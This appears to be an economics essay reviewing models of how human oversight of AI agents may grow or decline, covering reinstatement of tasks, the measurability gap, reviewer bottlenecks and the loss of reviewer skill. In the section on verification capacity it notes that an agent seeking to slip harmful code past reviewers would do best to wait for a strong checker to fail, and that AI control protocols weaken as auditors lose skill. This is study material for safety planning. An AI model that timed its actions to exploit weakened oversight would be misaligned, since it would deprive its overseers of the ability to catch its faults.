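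In a follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue that new work helps labour because it requires expertise that is necessary and also scarce, since few people have had time to acquire it. They define new work as job titles that appear for the first time in the Census Bureau's index of occupations. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Earlier researchers had to assume that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5% of its workers were doing new work. Autor and colleagues could instead read what individual workers wrote on their census forms and compare their pay.

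*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 18% of workers in 2011–23 were doing new work. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be doing it than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county, and younger workers were more likely than older ones. New work paid about 1.8% more than comparable older work. The premium was nearly 5% for job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, and about 9% for those linked to a new technology. Technology-linked titles from the 1980s and 1990s paid about 3.5% more, and those from the 1970s paid no premium.

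Autor and colleagues interpret this pattern as expertise becoming less scarce as it spreads. But they compare job titles of different ages in the same years, so the titles from the 1970s may have been worse jobs from the start. Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern when they traced 6,259 technologies through patents and 300 million job postings. The share of jobs associated with a technology that required a degree fell from 57% when the technology was new to 34% after 80 years. If overseeing agents follows this course, the first specialists will be young, highly educated and well paid, and their advantage will shrink as others learn the work. A technology in that study took 35 years to reach its largest presence in the job market, and AI agents could change what oversight involves many times in that period.

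### Why oversight might stay human

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that oversight will become a large part of human work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most future human tasks will involve specifying what AI should do or controlling it.

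The fullest version of this argument for software is Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Agents are reducing the work of execution, but Narayanan estimates that execution was only about a third of the job to begin with. The other two parts may be growing. In this account, an engineer is like a crane operator, who has to understand and control the machine that does the lifting.

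Narayanan also compares the change with the move from rowing boats to powered ships. Rowers decided where to go while they rowed, so steering was not a separate job. Once engines replaced rowing, ships needed dozens of specialists to navigate and run them. He sees a similar split in AI research, where the people who evaluate agents are beginning to form a separate community from the people who build them, with its own methods. This is a much better example of reinstatement than an engineer with more time for code review, because the specialists do work that was not a separate job before.

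A new task benefits people only if they have a comparative advantage in it, and Narayanan gives two reasons to expect that they will have one in oversight. First, AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, which include writing code that passes a test but not deciding what the test should have measured. Second, each improvement in a general-purpose model creates more evaluation work, because somebody has to find out whether the model is now good enough for legal work, journalism and every other use.

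His team's measurements support the idea that capable agents still need watching. In models released by three leading companies over about two years, accuracy on two benchmarks rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability here covers whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its environment, recognises its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can let it do those alone, but if it succeeds 70% of the time and can fail unpredictably on any task, somebody has to check all of them.

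Much of Narayanan's other evidence concerns a different part of the framework, the productivity effect, in which cheaper output leads customers to want much more of it. He points out that the number of software engineers has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since the days of machine code, despite repeated large gains in productivity, and that AI has not put radiologists or translators out of work. These examples suggest that demand for software could keep growing, but they are little help in predicting whether people or machines will check that software.

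Narayanan's claim that change will be slow also fits AI developers poorly. He expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, as factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. But Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. Whatever slows adoption in a hospital or a bank, and so protects human work there, is unlikely to protect it for long in the companies that make the agents.

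*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a deeper objection: people moved into mental work when machines took over physical work, and it isn't clear where they would move if machines took over mental work too. A crane operator keeps a job because a crane has no judgement, but a coding agent can both write and review code. To answer this objection, Narayanan has to argue that AI will improve more slowly at evaluating work than at doing it. That is plausible for vague questions, such as whether a product serves its users well, but less plausible for finding planted bugs, because developers already know the right answer and can train an agent on it.

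Part of Narayanan's argument is about what people ought to do. He warns that researchers who automate peer review would give AI systems control over the direction of science, and calls this "a trap". People might reasonably keep a task for that reason even after machines can do it better and more cheaply. The task-based framework could not have predicted that choice, because it explains who does a task by comparative advantage.

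### An attempt to count the new jobs

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) apply the framework to AI agents and try to quantify the new work. They scored 236 American occupations for exposure to agents that can complete entire workflows. They calculated the scores by multiplying the importance of a task by estimates of how well AI can do it, how much of the workflow an agent can cover without help, and how fast companies in the region will adopt agents. They also list seventeen new kinds of job. Five are in operations and oversight, and involve work such as monitoring agents, reviewing the quality of their output and handling incidents. The rest involve designing workflows, directing agents in a particular field, and governance.

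Gupta and Kumar start from about 580,000 workers in exposed administrative, financial and legal occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area. If 10% of these workers lose their positions, 58,000 jobs disappear, and a reinstatement ratio of 50–80% gives 29,000 to 46,000 new ones. If 30% lose their positions, the same ratio gives 87,000 to 139,000 new jobs.

The calculation depends entirely on the ratio, which Gupta and Kumar acknowledge is a plausible range rather than a statistic that Acemoglu and Restrepo reported. The closest figures in the American decomposition imply a ratio of about 98% before 1987 and 50% afterwards. Because the ratio roughly halved between those periods, it is a poor basis for forecasting a third. It also describes yearly changes in economy-wide labour demand from new tasks of every kind, not jobs in one city within three years. In the original model, automation and new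 tasks are separate developments, so a given amount of displacement need not produce a fixed amount of new work.

One of Gupta and Kumar's examples suggests far fewer oversight jobs. In it, one person catches the remaining errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, 58,000 lost jobs would create about 1,200 reviewing jobs, or 2% of the number lost. The other new roles would have to supply nearly all of the remaining 28,000 or more jobs. Gupta and Kumar also cite about 1,500 advertisements for AI reviewers on Indeed, but those cover the entire United States.

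Gupta and Kumar's displacement estimates are also uncertain. Across 296 pairs of occupations and regions, exposure scores had almost no correlation with changes in employment from 2023 to 2024 (−0.04). In 2025, employment in the more exposed industries fell by 0.6% over a year while healthcare employment grew by 3.6%, but they accept that interest rates and the recovery from the pandemic also affected those industries. Depending on how fast they assume companies will adopt agents, between 2.5% and 87.3% of Bay Area occupations could cross their threshold for moderate risk by 2027.

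Gupta and Kumar conclude that the new jobs will not require programming. They expect employers to want a former paralegal who can spot an invented clause, or a financial analyst who can find a circular assumption in an agent's spreadsheet. That is sensible for banks and law firms, but their sample contains no computing occupations. Their general point is that an overseer needs to know the field in which the agent works. At an AI developer, that field is software and machine learning, so overseers there do need to be able to read code.

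### What the model leaves open

Gupta and Kumar had to get their list of roles from deployments they had seen and from job advertisements, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's model does not include one. The model represents a new task as a rise in N. Raising N from 1 to 1.1 gives people a tenth more of the line of tasks to work on, but does not specify whether they spend it reading code, interviewing customers or writing safety reports.

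The model also has only one kind of labour, so a wage bill of 90 could pay three exceptional auditors or thirty ordinary ones. The equations don't show whether the engineers whose coding work disappeared will get the new oversight work, or how long they would need to learn it. Autor and colleagues fill part of this gap by showing that new work usually requires scarce expertise, but they can identify new work only after enough people are doing it for the Census Bureau to notice. Their method will also miss an engineer who starts supervising agents without changing job title.

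A more serious difficulty is that the model defines new tasks as ones in which people have a comparative advantage. Calling oversight a new task therefore assumes what a developer would want to find out. In the worked example, the new oversight tasks sit between 1 and 1.1, well above what agents can do. If agents could do them from the start, they would be new work for machines, and the labour share would stay at 50%. The model also allows the threshold, I, to keep rising. If I goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after the new tasks appear, people again do half of the tasks. In a 2018 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo let firms choose how much to invest in automation and in new tasks, but here both I and N are set outside the model.

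### How new each of the six tasks is

Designing tests and audits is the strongest candidate for a new task. Software teams have always tested programs, but they didn't have to ask whether a program would do the same thing twice or detect its own failures. Measuring this for agents is already a specialism, as Narayanan describes, and it grows as people find new uses for models. The framework predicts more jobs here, and evidence from earlier kinds of new work suggests that young, highly educated people will take them first and earn a wage premium until the methods become standard.

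Live monitoring is partly new. Engineers have watched servers for decades, but following an agent's plans and stopping a harmful one requires different knowledge. Even so, if one person can monitor fifty agents, there will be few of these jobs unless the number of agents grows enormously. Diagnosis is also partly new. Agents are already taking over the old task of finding out why a training job crashed, but no engineer ten years ago had to find out why an agent misread its instructions. The task-based framework predicts displacement in ordinary debugging and reinstatement in explaining agents' behaviour, for as long as people explain it better than agents do.

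Specification and review are mostly old tasks, so any growth in them should come from the productivity effect. Cheaper code makes it worthwhile to build more products, and someone has to decide what each should do. More code could also keep many reviewers busy, provided that agents don't learn to review it first. This view therefore allows for more reviewers than skill-biased technical change, which predicts a few highly paid experts. The only new parts of specification and review are those that respond to the peculiarities of agents, such as writing limits for a system that may follow an instruction too literally.

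Correction seems to be the part of oversight least likely to create new work. Writing a patch is execution, and agents already do it. Deciding that a model needs retraining, and what the retraining should change, is a newer responsibility. But one decision can cover every copy of the model in use, so even rapid growth in the number of agents may create few such jobs.

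## The case that checking becomes the scarce input

Even if comparative advantage determines who should check an agent's work, those people may not have enough hours to do it. Agents let an engineer merge several times as much code as before, but reading speed has not risen to match. Some economists therefore expect checking to limit how much useful work agents can do. They expect the gains to go to people who can tell sound work from work that only looks sound.

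### Two costs and four zones

The fullest version of this argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They number tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, then compare two costs. Having an agent do task i costs

cA = i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Having a person check the result costs

cH = w·t / x

where w is the wage, x is the checker's experience, and t is the feedback latency, meaning how long it takes for a mistake to show. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but a bad investment can look healthy for years. Catalini and colleagues count all of that time as a cost, because whoever approved the work remains answerable until the outcome is known. Experience reduces the cost by letting an expert foresee the outcome instead of waiting for it.

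Firms automate a task when cA is below the wage. They can afford to check it when cH is below a budget, B, which is the most they will pay for safety on that task. The two conditions divide all work into four zones, shown here with examples from a software company:

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper | Safe industrial zone: a formatting fix with a reliable test | Runaway risk zone: a large rewrite whose faults appear months later |
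| Person is cheaper | Human artisan zone: installing a server | Pure tacit zone: deciding what to build in five years' time |

In the runaway risk zone, firms save money by using agents but can't afford to check the results. A task can move there without any change in the agent. Suppose the wage is 100, t is 2, experience x is 4 and the budget is 60. Checking costs 50, so the firm checks. If experienced staff leave and x falls to 3, checking costs about 67 and the firm stops. Hiring someone with twice the original experience wouldn't help if that person earned three times the wage, because checking would then cost 75.

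The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to check. If those shares are 70% and 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap can understate the danger, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, because agents may not do some of the checkable tasks. If only 40% of tasks fall in both groups, agents do 30% of all tasks unchecked.

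Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because K grows with investment in computing, whereas w, t, x and B depend on people and institutions. They take the growth of K as given and don't estimate either cost from data. Their forecast therefore depends on the assumption that people and institutions adapt slowly.

### Why measurability replaces skill

Skill-biased technical change protects difficult work, but Catalini and colleagues argue that the next wave will be "measurability-biased". A task is measurable if data can capture what counts as doing it well. Agents can then learn it, however many years of training a person would need, and pay for it falls towards the cost of computing. Pay rises for work that nobody has learned to measure, but can collapse as soon as somebody does. Finding out why training jobs crash is hard but measurable, because data can show whether the crashes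 stop. Judging whether customers will trust a new feature requires no advanced degree but is much harder to measure.

In their model, effective labour is

U^(1−α) · M^α

where U is unmeasured work, M is measurable work by people and agents, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Only agent work that people can afford to check counts towards M. With α at 0.5, quadrupling M doubles effective labour, and it also doubles what an extra hour of unmeasured work adds. But if a firm doubles its agents while the checkable share of their work falls from 60% to 30%, M doesn't grow at all.

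The formula gives a weaker result than the argument it is meant to support. It sets the elasticity of substitution between U and M at 1, so if each input earns what it adds to output, unmeasured work receives a constant share of the combined earnings, however abundant agents become. Checking would take a growing share only if the elasticity were below 1. Catalini and colleagues chose 1 for simplicity. Gan assumes a value below 1 in an extension of his model, but has no data to estimate it with.

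### Threats to the supply of checkers

Experience in Catalini and colleagues' model comes from doing measurable work or from deliberate practice, and it fades at a steady rate. It settles at

x = (Tm + Ts) / d

where Tm and Ts are the shares of time that people spend on measurable work and on practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on measurable work, don't practise, and lose 10% of their experience a year, x is 5. If agents then reduce that half to a fifth, x falls to 2 and checking costs two and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because the measurable work that disappears is what junior staff used to learn from. Practice in simulators can replace some of it, but an agent can also learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

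Experts who keep checking create a different problem, because their explanations become training data for the next agent. When a reviewer rejects the export fix and explains that it exposes other customers' conversations, that explanation becomes a labelled example. An expert who refuses to supply such examples achieves little, because another expert will do it for the fee. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". It should be strongest at AI developers, where the same company employs the reviewers, stores their comments and trains the model.

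A firm that runs short of human checkers can use another AI model to check the agent's work. The price of checking then falls with the price of computing, which appears to close the measurability gap. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots. If an agent makes 100 errors and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, 10 get through. If the checker finds the same mistakes plausible, it might miss 60, while the firm believes it has checked everything. Catalini and colleagues assume in their economic model that the increase in missed errors is large, but its actual size depends on which AI models a firm pairs and what they are checking.

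### When output doubles and the number of checkers doesn't

Gan's account of the bottleneck is simpler and easier to test. Let G be the number of candidate outputs, V the human capacity for checking, and κ the amount of that capacity each candidate needs if people do all the checking that requires judgement. A share m of checking is mechanical, so software can do any amount of it. The share of output that gets checked is

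φ = min{1, m + (1 − m)·V/(κ·G)}

Suppose m is 0.2 and people have time for half of the checking that falls to them. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If agents then double the number of candidates and nobody hires more reviewers, people have time for only a quarter of their checking, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. For a team that goes from 100 changes a week to 200, the amount checked rises from the equivalent of 60 changes to 80, but the amount unchecked triples from 40 to 120. If m is 1, the checked share stays at 1 whatever the volume.

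The equation describes only how much gets checked. Gan points out that it doesn't give the error rate of the unchecked work or show how reviewers divide their attention. A team that reviews its riskiest changes first may lose little safety when φ falls.

Gan's labour equation reserves a minimum share of evaluation, r, for people. He sets r at the same level for every occupation, though he accepts that licensing and liability probably make it vary. This minimum fits awkwardly with the case where m reaches 1 and software can do all the checking, because the equation would still include human evaluation work when people had nothing left to inspect. That work would presumably consist of signing off and taking responsibility, for which a company needs someone with authority but not necessarily someone who can find a fault.

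The later supply of evaluators depends on two further equations. An evaluator's skill, v, changes from one year to the next according to

v(next year) = (1 − δv)·v + Φ(λ·e·s)

where δv is the rate at which skill fades, e·s is the amount of execution that people still do, and Φ and λ convert this practice into skill. The number of senior evaluators, S, follows

S(next year) = (1 − δs)·S + μ·N(L years ago)

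where N is the number of people entering the field, L is the time they take to become senior, μ is the fraction who get there, and δs is the fraction of seniors who leave each year. Total capacity is S multiplied by average skill.

If a field has 100 senior evaluators and permanently halves its entry-level hiring, S stays at 100 for L years and then drifts towards 50. Under Gan's illustrative departure rate of 3.3% a year, S takes about 21 more years to reach 75, so a shortage caused by today's hiring would hardly affect how an AI developer staffs oversight in the next few years. A decline in skill could be more urgent. Gan applies the skill equation to future cohorts, but the equation contains no delay, so if applied to engineers who have already stopped writing code, it would imply a decline from the first year. Gan treats the whole pipeline as an untested hypothesis.

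### Prediction and judgment

Earlier researchers also expected cheap AI to raise the value of what people add, but for a different reason. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat AI as a technology of prediction, which uses known information to fill in what is missing. Judgment, in their sense, is the effort of working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to refuse an honest customer.

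Suppose software estimates a 1% chance that the export fix leaks data. Releasing a sound fix this week is worth 1 to the company. If a leak would cost 50, the expected value of releasing is 0.99 − 0.50, so the team should go ahead. If a leak would cost 200, the expected value is 0.99 − 2.00, so the team should wait, even though the prediction is the same. Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as judgment isn't too difficult, but they assume that only people can exercise it.

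Their later work relaxes this assumption and allows generative AI to supply some judgment. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, from opportunity judgment, which is noticing that something could be improved. If a worker spots another improvement with probability γ each time, and each improvement is worth M, the process is worth γM/(1 − γ). That is 4M when γ is 0.8 and 9M when γ is 0.9, so a tool that doubles M adds more than twice as much value for the worker with the higher γ. Tools also replace skill at implementation, so inequality may fall at first and rise later. The initial fall would be consistent with the early finding that novices gained most from AI assistants.

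Catalini and colleagues reply that a person who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred. They also expect agents to learn judgment from records of how people exercised it. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, think full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because a firm would have to specify all the judgment in advance. This disagreement affects whom a developer should hire. A few people with excellent judgment could be enough if judgment is scarce, but if checking time is scarce, even they will fall behind without more colleagues or better tools.

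### Whether checking has to take human time

In Catalini's model, cH = w·t/x, a better test reduces t, the time a person needs to check the work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about his research, says this time is "fixed by biology" for complex work, but the model doesn't require that. For example, a team with no test for conversations leaking between accounts learns about a leak when a customer complains, whereas two dummy accounts and a short script would reveal it in seconds.

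Catalini and colleagues accept that tools can do this, but they count a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as with a unit test. Under that definition, the remaining checking is human because all other checking has been reclassified, so the claim that checking depends on people is partly true by definition. The useful question is how quickly firms can automate human checks. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that, for firms that assemble work from agents, the constraint should weaken as evaluation tools improve if checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in those tools.

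The number of human hours isn't fixed either. Gan tested this with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, and the number of reviews rose 16-fold. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021, partly because the organisers began requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, mostly before 2024. This is one conference and not a causal test, but it suggests that institutions can find many more checkers by requiring people to check, with some loss of care.

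Developers can likewise move engineers from writing code to reviewing it. But an engineer who used to spend a fifth of the week on review can increase that time at most fivefold, which is less than Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. To make up the difference, developers would have to add staff, review each line less carefully, or automate more checks.

How much checking grows with output also depends on what the checking is for. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human verification grows in proportion to the agent's output unless the agent can reliably verify itself, because a meaningful check must inspect at least some fraction of the work. That is right if the aim is to catch every fault, but measuring how common faults are takes far less checking. A random sample of 400 changes gives the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the agents made ten thousand changes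 or a million. But if one change in ten thousand leaks data, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of including a leak. A few auditors can therefore monitor the ordinary quality of many agents' work by sampling, but catching rare disasters still requires checking every change.

People may also check less than they have time for. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and a full check takes an hour. Delegating, checking and redoing the failures takes 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours on average. Delegating without checking takes almost no time, so it is the quickest choice unless undetected errors have consequences for the worker. Design can change this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews research that found people engaged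 more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of that evidence predates agents that work on long tasks.

Companies face a similar choice, and Catalini and colleagues predict that they will buy too little checking because each pays for its own checks while others share the benefits. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) is less definite. In its model, owners pay for verification to discourage agents from pursuing a proxy for the real goal. If firms have no common risk, owners may even buy too much verification. If they do, shifting some spending from extra agents to verification improves welfare, even in cases where adding verification alone would not. Catalini and colleagues' proposal to make firms liable for failures is therefore strongest for harms that spread beyond the firm.

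### How measurability sorts the six tasks

Measurability explains one thing that skill level can't, which is why agents took over expert debugging before they could be trusted to choose a product's goals. But it divides each of the six tasks internally more than it separates one from another:

| Task | Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | whether the instructions cover a list of known cases | what customers want and won't tolerate |
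| Reviewing | test results and familiar bugs | whether a change is fit for use |
| Live monitoring | breaches of fixed limits | strange behaviour within the limits |
| Designing tests and audits | error rates in a sample | which failures to look for |
| Diagnosing | whether a fix stops a crash | why an agent misread its instructions |
| Correcting | whether a patch works | whether a retrained model is better overall |

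The idea also risks becoming circular, because it is easy to call a task measurable after an agent has learned it. A fair test would have to classify tasks beforehand. For example, it could start from the prediction that agents will learn to find planted bugs well before they learn to notice that a correct program does something customers will hate. Measurability is a better guide than skill to which work remains for people, but skill is a better guide to who can do that work, because experience determines how much time and effort a person needs to check the unmeasured part.

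Both this view and skill-biased technical change predict that knowledge of customers will become more valuable for specification. *The Novelty Bottleneck* adds that the human effort needed depends on how new the task is, because an agent can infer the details of a routine request but not of an unfamiliar one. Routine specification should therefore lose value along with coding.

Reviewing should take the most hours, since every change needs some assurance and the volume of review work is growing fastest. Unlike skill-biased technical change, this view allows for many reviewers, until companies build checks that replace them. Reviewers who judge whether a change is fit for use will keep their value, while those who mostly catch familiar bugs will lose out, even if the bugs are technically difficult.

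Public accounts of live monitoring describe recording what agents do much more often than judging it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear monitoring traces in 37, but clearly independent validators in only 4 and recovery mechanisms in 2. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts don't show how common such controls are in practice. The counts do suggest that a company could collect excellent records and still lack people or systems able to act on them.

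People who design audits are well placed because one good audit can cover a growing volume of work. They also suffer most from the codifier's curse. Every failure they learn to detect becomes a test that can run without them, so their value depends on finding new kinds of failure.

Predictions based on measurability and on skill level differ most for diagnosis. Tracing an obscure crash takes expertise, but the result is measurable, so the view that checking becomes the scarce input predicts falling pay for this work. Explaining why an agent behaved as it did should hold its value for longer, because there is often no reliable answer to compare an explanation with.

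Small corrections should lose value for the same reason as ordinary debugging. Retraining decisions are expensive to check, though, because their side effects may take months to appear, which makes t large. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that companies will either pay senior people well to take responsibility for these decisions or, if they don't have to bear the cost of mistakes, approve them with too little scrutiny.

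## The case that automation reduces the skill needed to check it

Catalini and colleagues expect checkers to lose experience as agents take over the work that provides it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch and step in when something went wrong.

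Operators had learned how to intervene by running the plant by hand. People struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practice. An experienced operator who only monitors the plant therefore loses skill, but still has to take over when the plant behaves abnormally and needs a better-than-average operator. Bainbridge noted that automated plants still relied on people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. AI developers are probably in a similar position, since most people who review agents' code learned by writing code themselves.

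In the wage equation of skill-biased technical change, the supply of skilled workers is set outside the model. In the task-based framework, people's productivity at each task, γL(z), is fixed. Bainbridge's argument implies that both depend on who does the work today. If a developer gives all its debugging to agents because they are relatively better at it, its staff will be worse at debugging in a few years, and probably worse at checking it too.

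Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for this:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here h is the share of cases people must work on to keep their skill steady, π is the share the AI gets wrong, φ is how much people learn from failures, and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.1, people must work on 50% of cases when the AI gets 10% wrong and 91% when it gets 1% wrong. These figures assume people learn only from failures. If checking a correct answer taught them a fifth as much as a failure does, the shares would be 26% and 32%. The required share would still rise as the AI improves, but much less steeply.

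### Why better tools can leave weaker reviewers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the most complete model of this problem. Li Gan, the economist who separated execution from evaluation, wrote it with Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their main example, a software team reviews changes with the help of an automated checker, but sometimes the checker is unavailable or the software changes in a way it can't handle. The team's verification capacity is its ability to detect a specified kind of error without the checker.

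A reviewer who rejects every change will catch every error, so a useful measure has to count false alarms as well. Gan and Gan use the standard one from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Reviewers who catch half of all errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound changes have a d′ of 1.645. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

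d′² = baseline + K + G

These reviewers have a d′² of 2.71. If the baseline for people without specialist training is 0.25, the specialists' extra capability, K, is 2.46. Adding a checker whose contribution, G, is 6.25 raises the total to 8.96, and the team then catches 91% of errors.

Capability changes over time according to

K(next period) = q·K + u

where q is the fraction that survives from one period to the next and u is what practice and training add. The organisation chooses u by comparing its cost with the errors it would prevent. Suppose the team has no specialist capability and a weak checker, with a G of 2.25. One unit of K raises detection from 47% to 59%. With a strong checker, with a G of 16, the same unit raises it from 99.1% to 99.4%. People are just as useful as before when the checker fails, but they add much less while it works, so the organisation invests less in them.

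Gan and Gan prove that a better checker never increases this investment in training if the team accepts a false-alarm rate above 2.28%. The result also holds at lower rates if the checker and the baseline evidence together catch at least half of all errors. A better checker may be a reason to train people more if the checker is weak and the team tolerates almost no false alarms. The team then catches so few errors that each piece of evidence can make the next one more useful. The proof assumes that people and the checker supply separate evidence. If experts are much better than novices at interpreting the checker's warnings, a better checker could raise the value of expertise.

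In a simulation with illustrative parameters, Gan and Gan compare three organisations after a long period in which the checker has worked:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability, K | Errors caught while checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
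| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These organisations foresee the loss of skill and bear all the consequences of their errors, so they aren't being careless. The one with the strongest checker also does best overall, missing 8.8% of errors over the long run compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. On these numbers, a better tool is worth the loss of skill, provided that errors are no more common or harmful when the tool fails.

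That condition may not hold for AI agents. An agent trying to get harmful code past its reviewers would do best to wait until the strongest checker failed after a long run, when reviewers would miss 78.5% of errors. Some developers' safety plans rely on AI control, in which a trusted model flags suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan point out that these protocols assume an audit always exposes an attack. If auditors lose skill, the protocols weaken even if the monitor and the audit budget stay the same.

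An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as catching half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this minimum costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and about 15% more with the strongest. Stricter targets soon become unrealistic, because catching 99% of errors without the checker would take more than six times the capability of the middle organisation. Organisations that don't bear all the harm from their errors fall even further short. With the middle checker, one that bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker fails.

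Gan and Gan cite studies in which doctors' and pilots' unaided performance was weaker when they routinely used automation, but none of the studies isolates lost practice as the cause.

### Why retraining comes too late

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails. Suppose it needs a capability of 1, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it meets its own standard only at the start. To stay at or above 1 for all four decisions, it must begin with

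1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% more than it needs on the first day. If training took eight periods, it would need to begin with 2.09. The company can hold less if trainees are already due to finish, if reviewers regain skill by checking manually during the interruption, or if the checker returns sooner.

The company may not notice that it has fallen below the requirement. Gan and Gan calculate that testing reviewers on 100 faulty and 100 sound changes measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half of all errors from reviewers who catch 90%, but the middle organisation's d′² would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice or training. Several periods could pass before a single test of that size clearly showed the decline.

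### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Reviewers also depend on knowledge that other people have found and shared. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how databases fail, from context-specific knowledge, such as why one database failed last night. People acquire both by working on a problem, but mostly they want the specific answer. An engineer who traces a rare bug gets a working system back, but would gain little from writing up the general lesson, even though it would help many other developers.

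An agent that supplies the specific answer removes most of the reason to do the work, and then nobody learns the general lesson either. In the model, if X is the precision of shared knowledge, E is what people's current effort adds and D is how fast the world changes, then

1 / X(next period) = 1 / (X + E) + D

With X at 4, E at 1 and D at 0.05, knowledge stays at 4. If agents halve E, knowledge gradually falls to about 2.9. It could fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own problems and so put in even less effort.

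How far knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the return to learning reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If effort responds more strongly, communities that start with too little knowledge lose all of it, and once agents' advice is accurate enough, every community loses all its knowledge. Long-run welfare therefore peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether regulators should make agents' advice less precise.

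A response of more than 4% is very strong, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it because their paper is purely theoretical. They accept that professional standards can keep effort from falling so sharply. An employer can also require its engineers to write up what they learn, because it benefits when their colleagues read it. That makes an AI company less vulnerable than Stack Overflow, the public question-and-answer site for programmers, where activity has fallen as people have turned to AI. For these companies, a gradual loss of shared knowledge is more plausible than a collapse.

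Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike, living for one period and learning only for immediate personal benefit. Real communities also contain senior experts who see it as their job to preserve knowledge and pass it on, much as grandmothers have helped to raise children throughout human history. AI agents don't remove these experts' reason for working, so the experts keep adding some knowledge and the total can't fall to zero.

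Robbins is right that knowledge wouldn't fall to zero, but what remains could still be small. In the example above, if senior experts add 0.1 each period and everyone else stops learning, knowledge settles at about 1.4, roughly a third of where it began. Today's senior experts will also need successors. Robbins proposes creating jobs in which senior practitioners audit AI outputs and turn the failures they find into standards and training data.

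### Who pays to train the next reviewers

Junior staff have traditionally accepted less than their routine work was worth in exchange for training. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI takes over much of that work. Juniors then have less to offer in return for training, but AI may also make fully trained experts more productive, which makes training more valuable.

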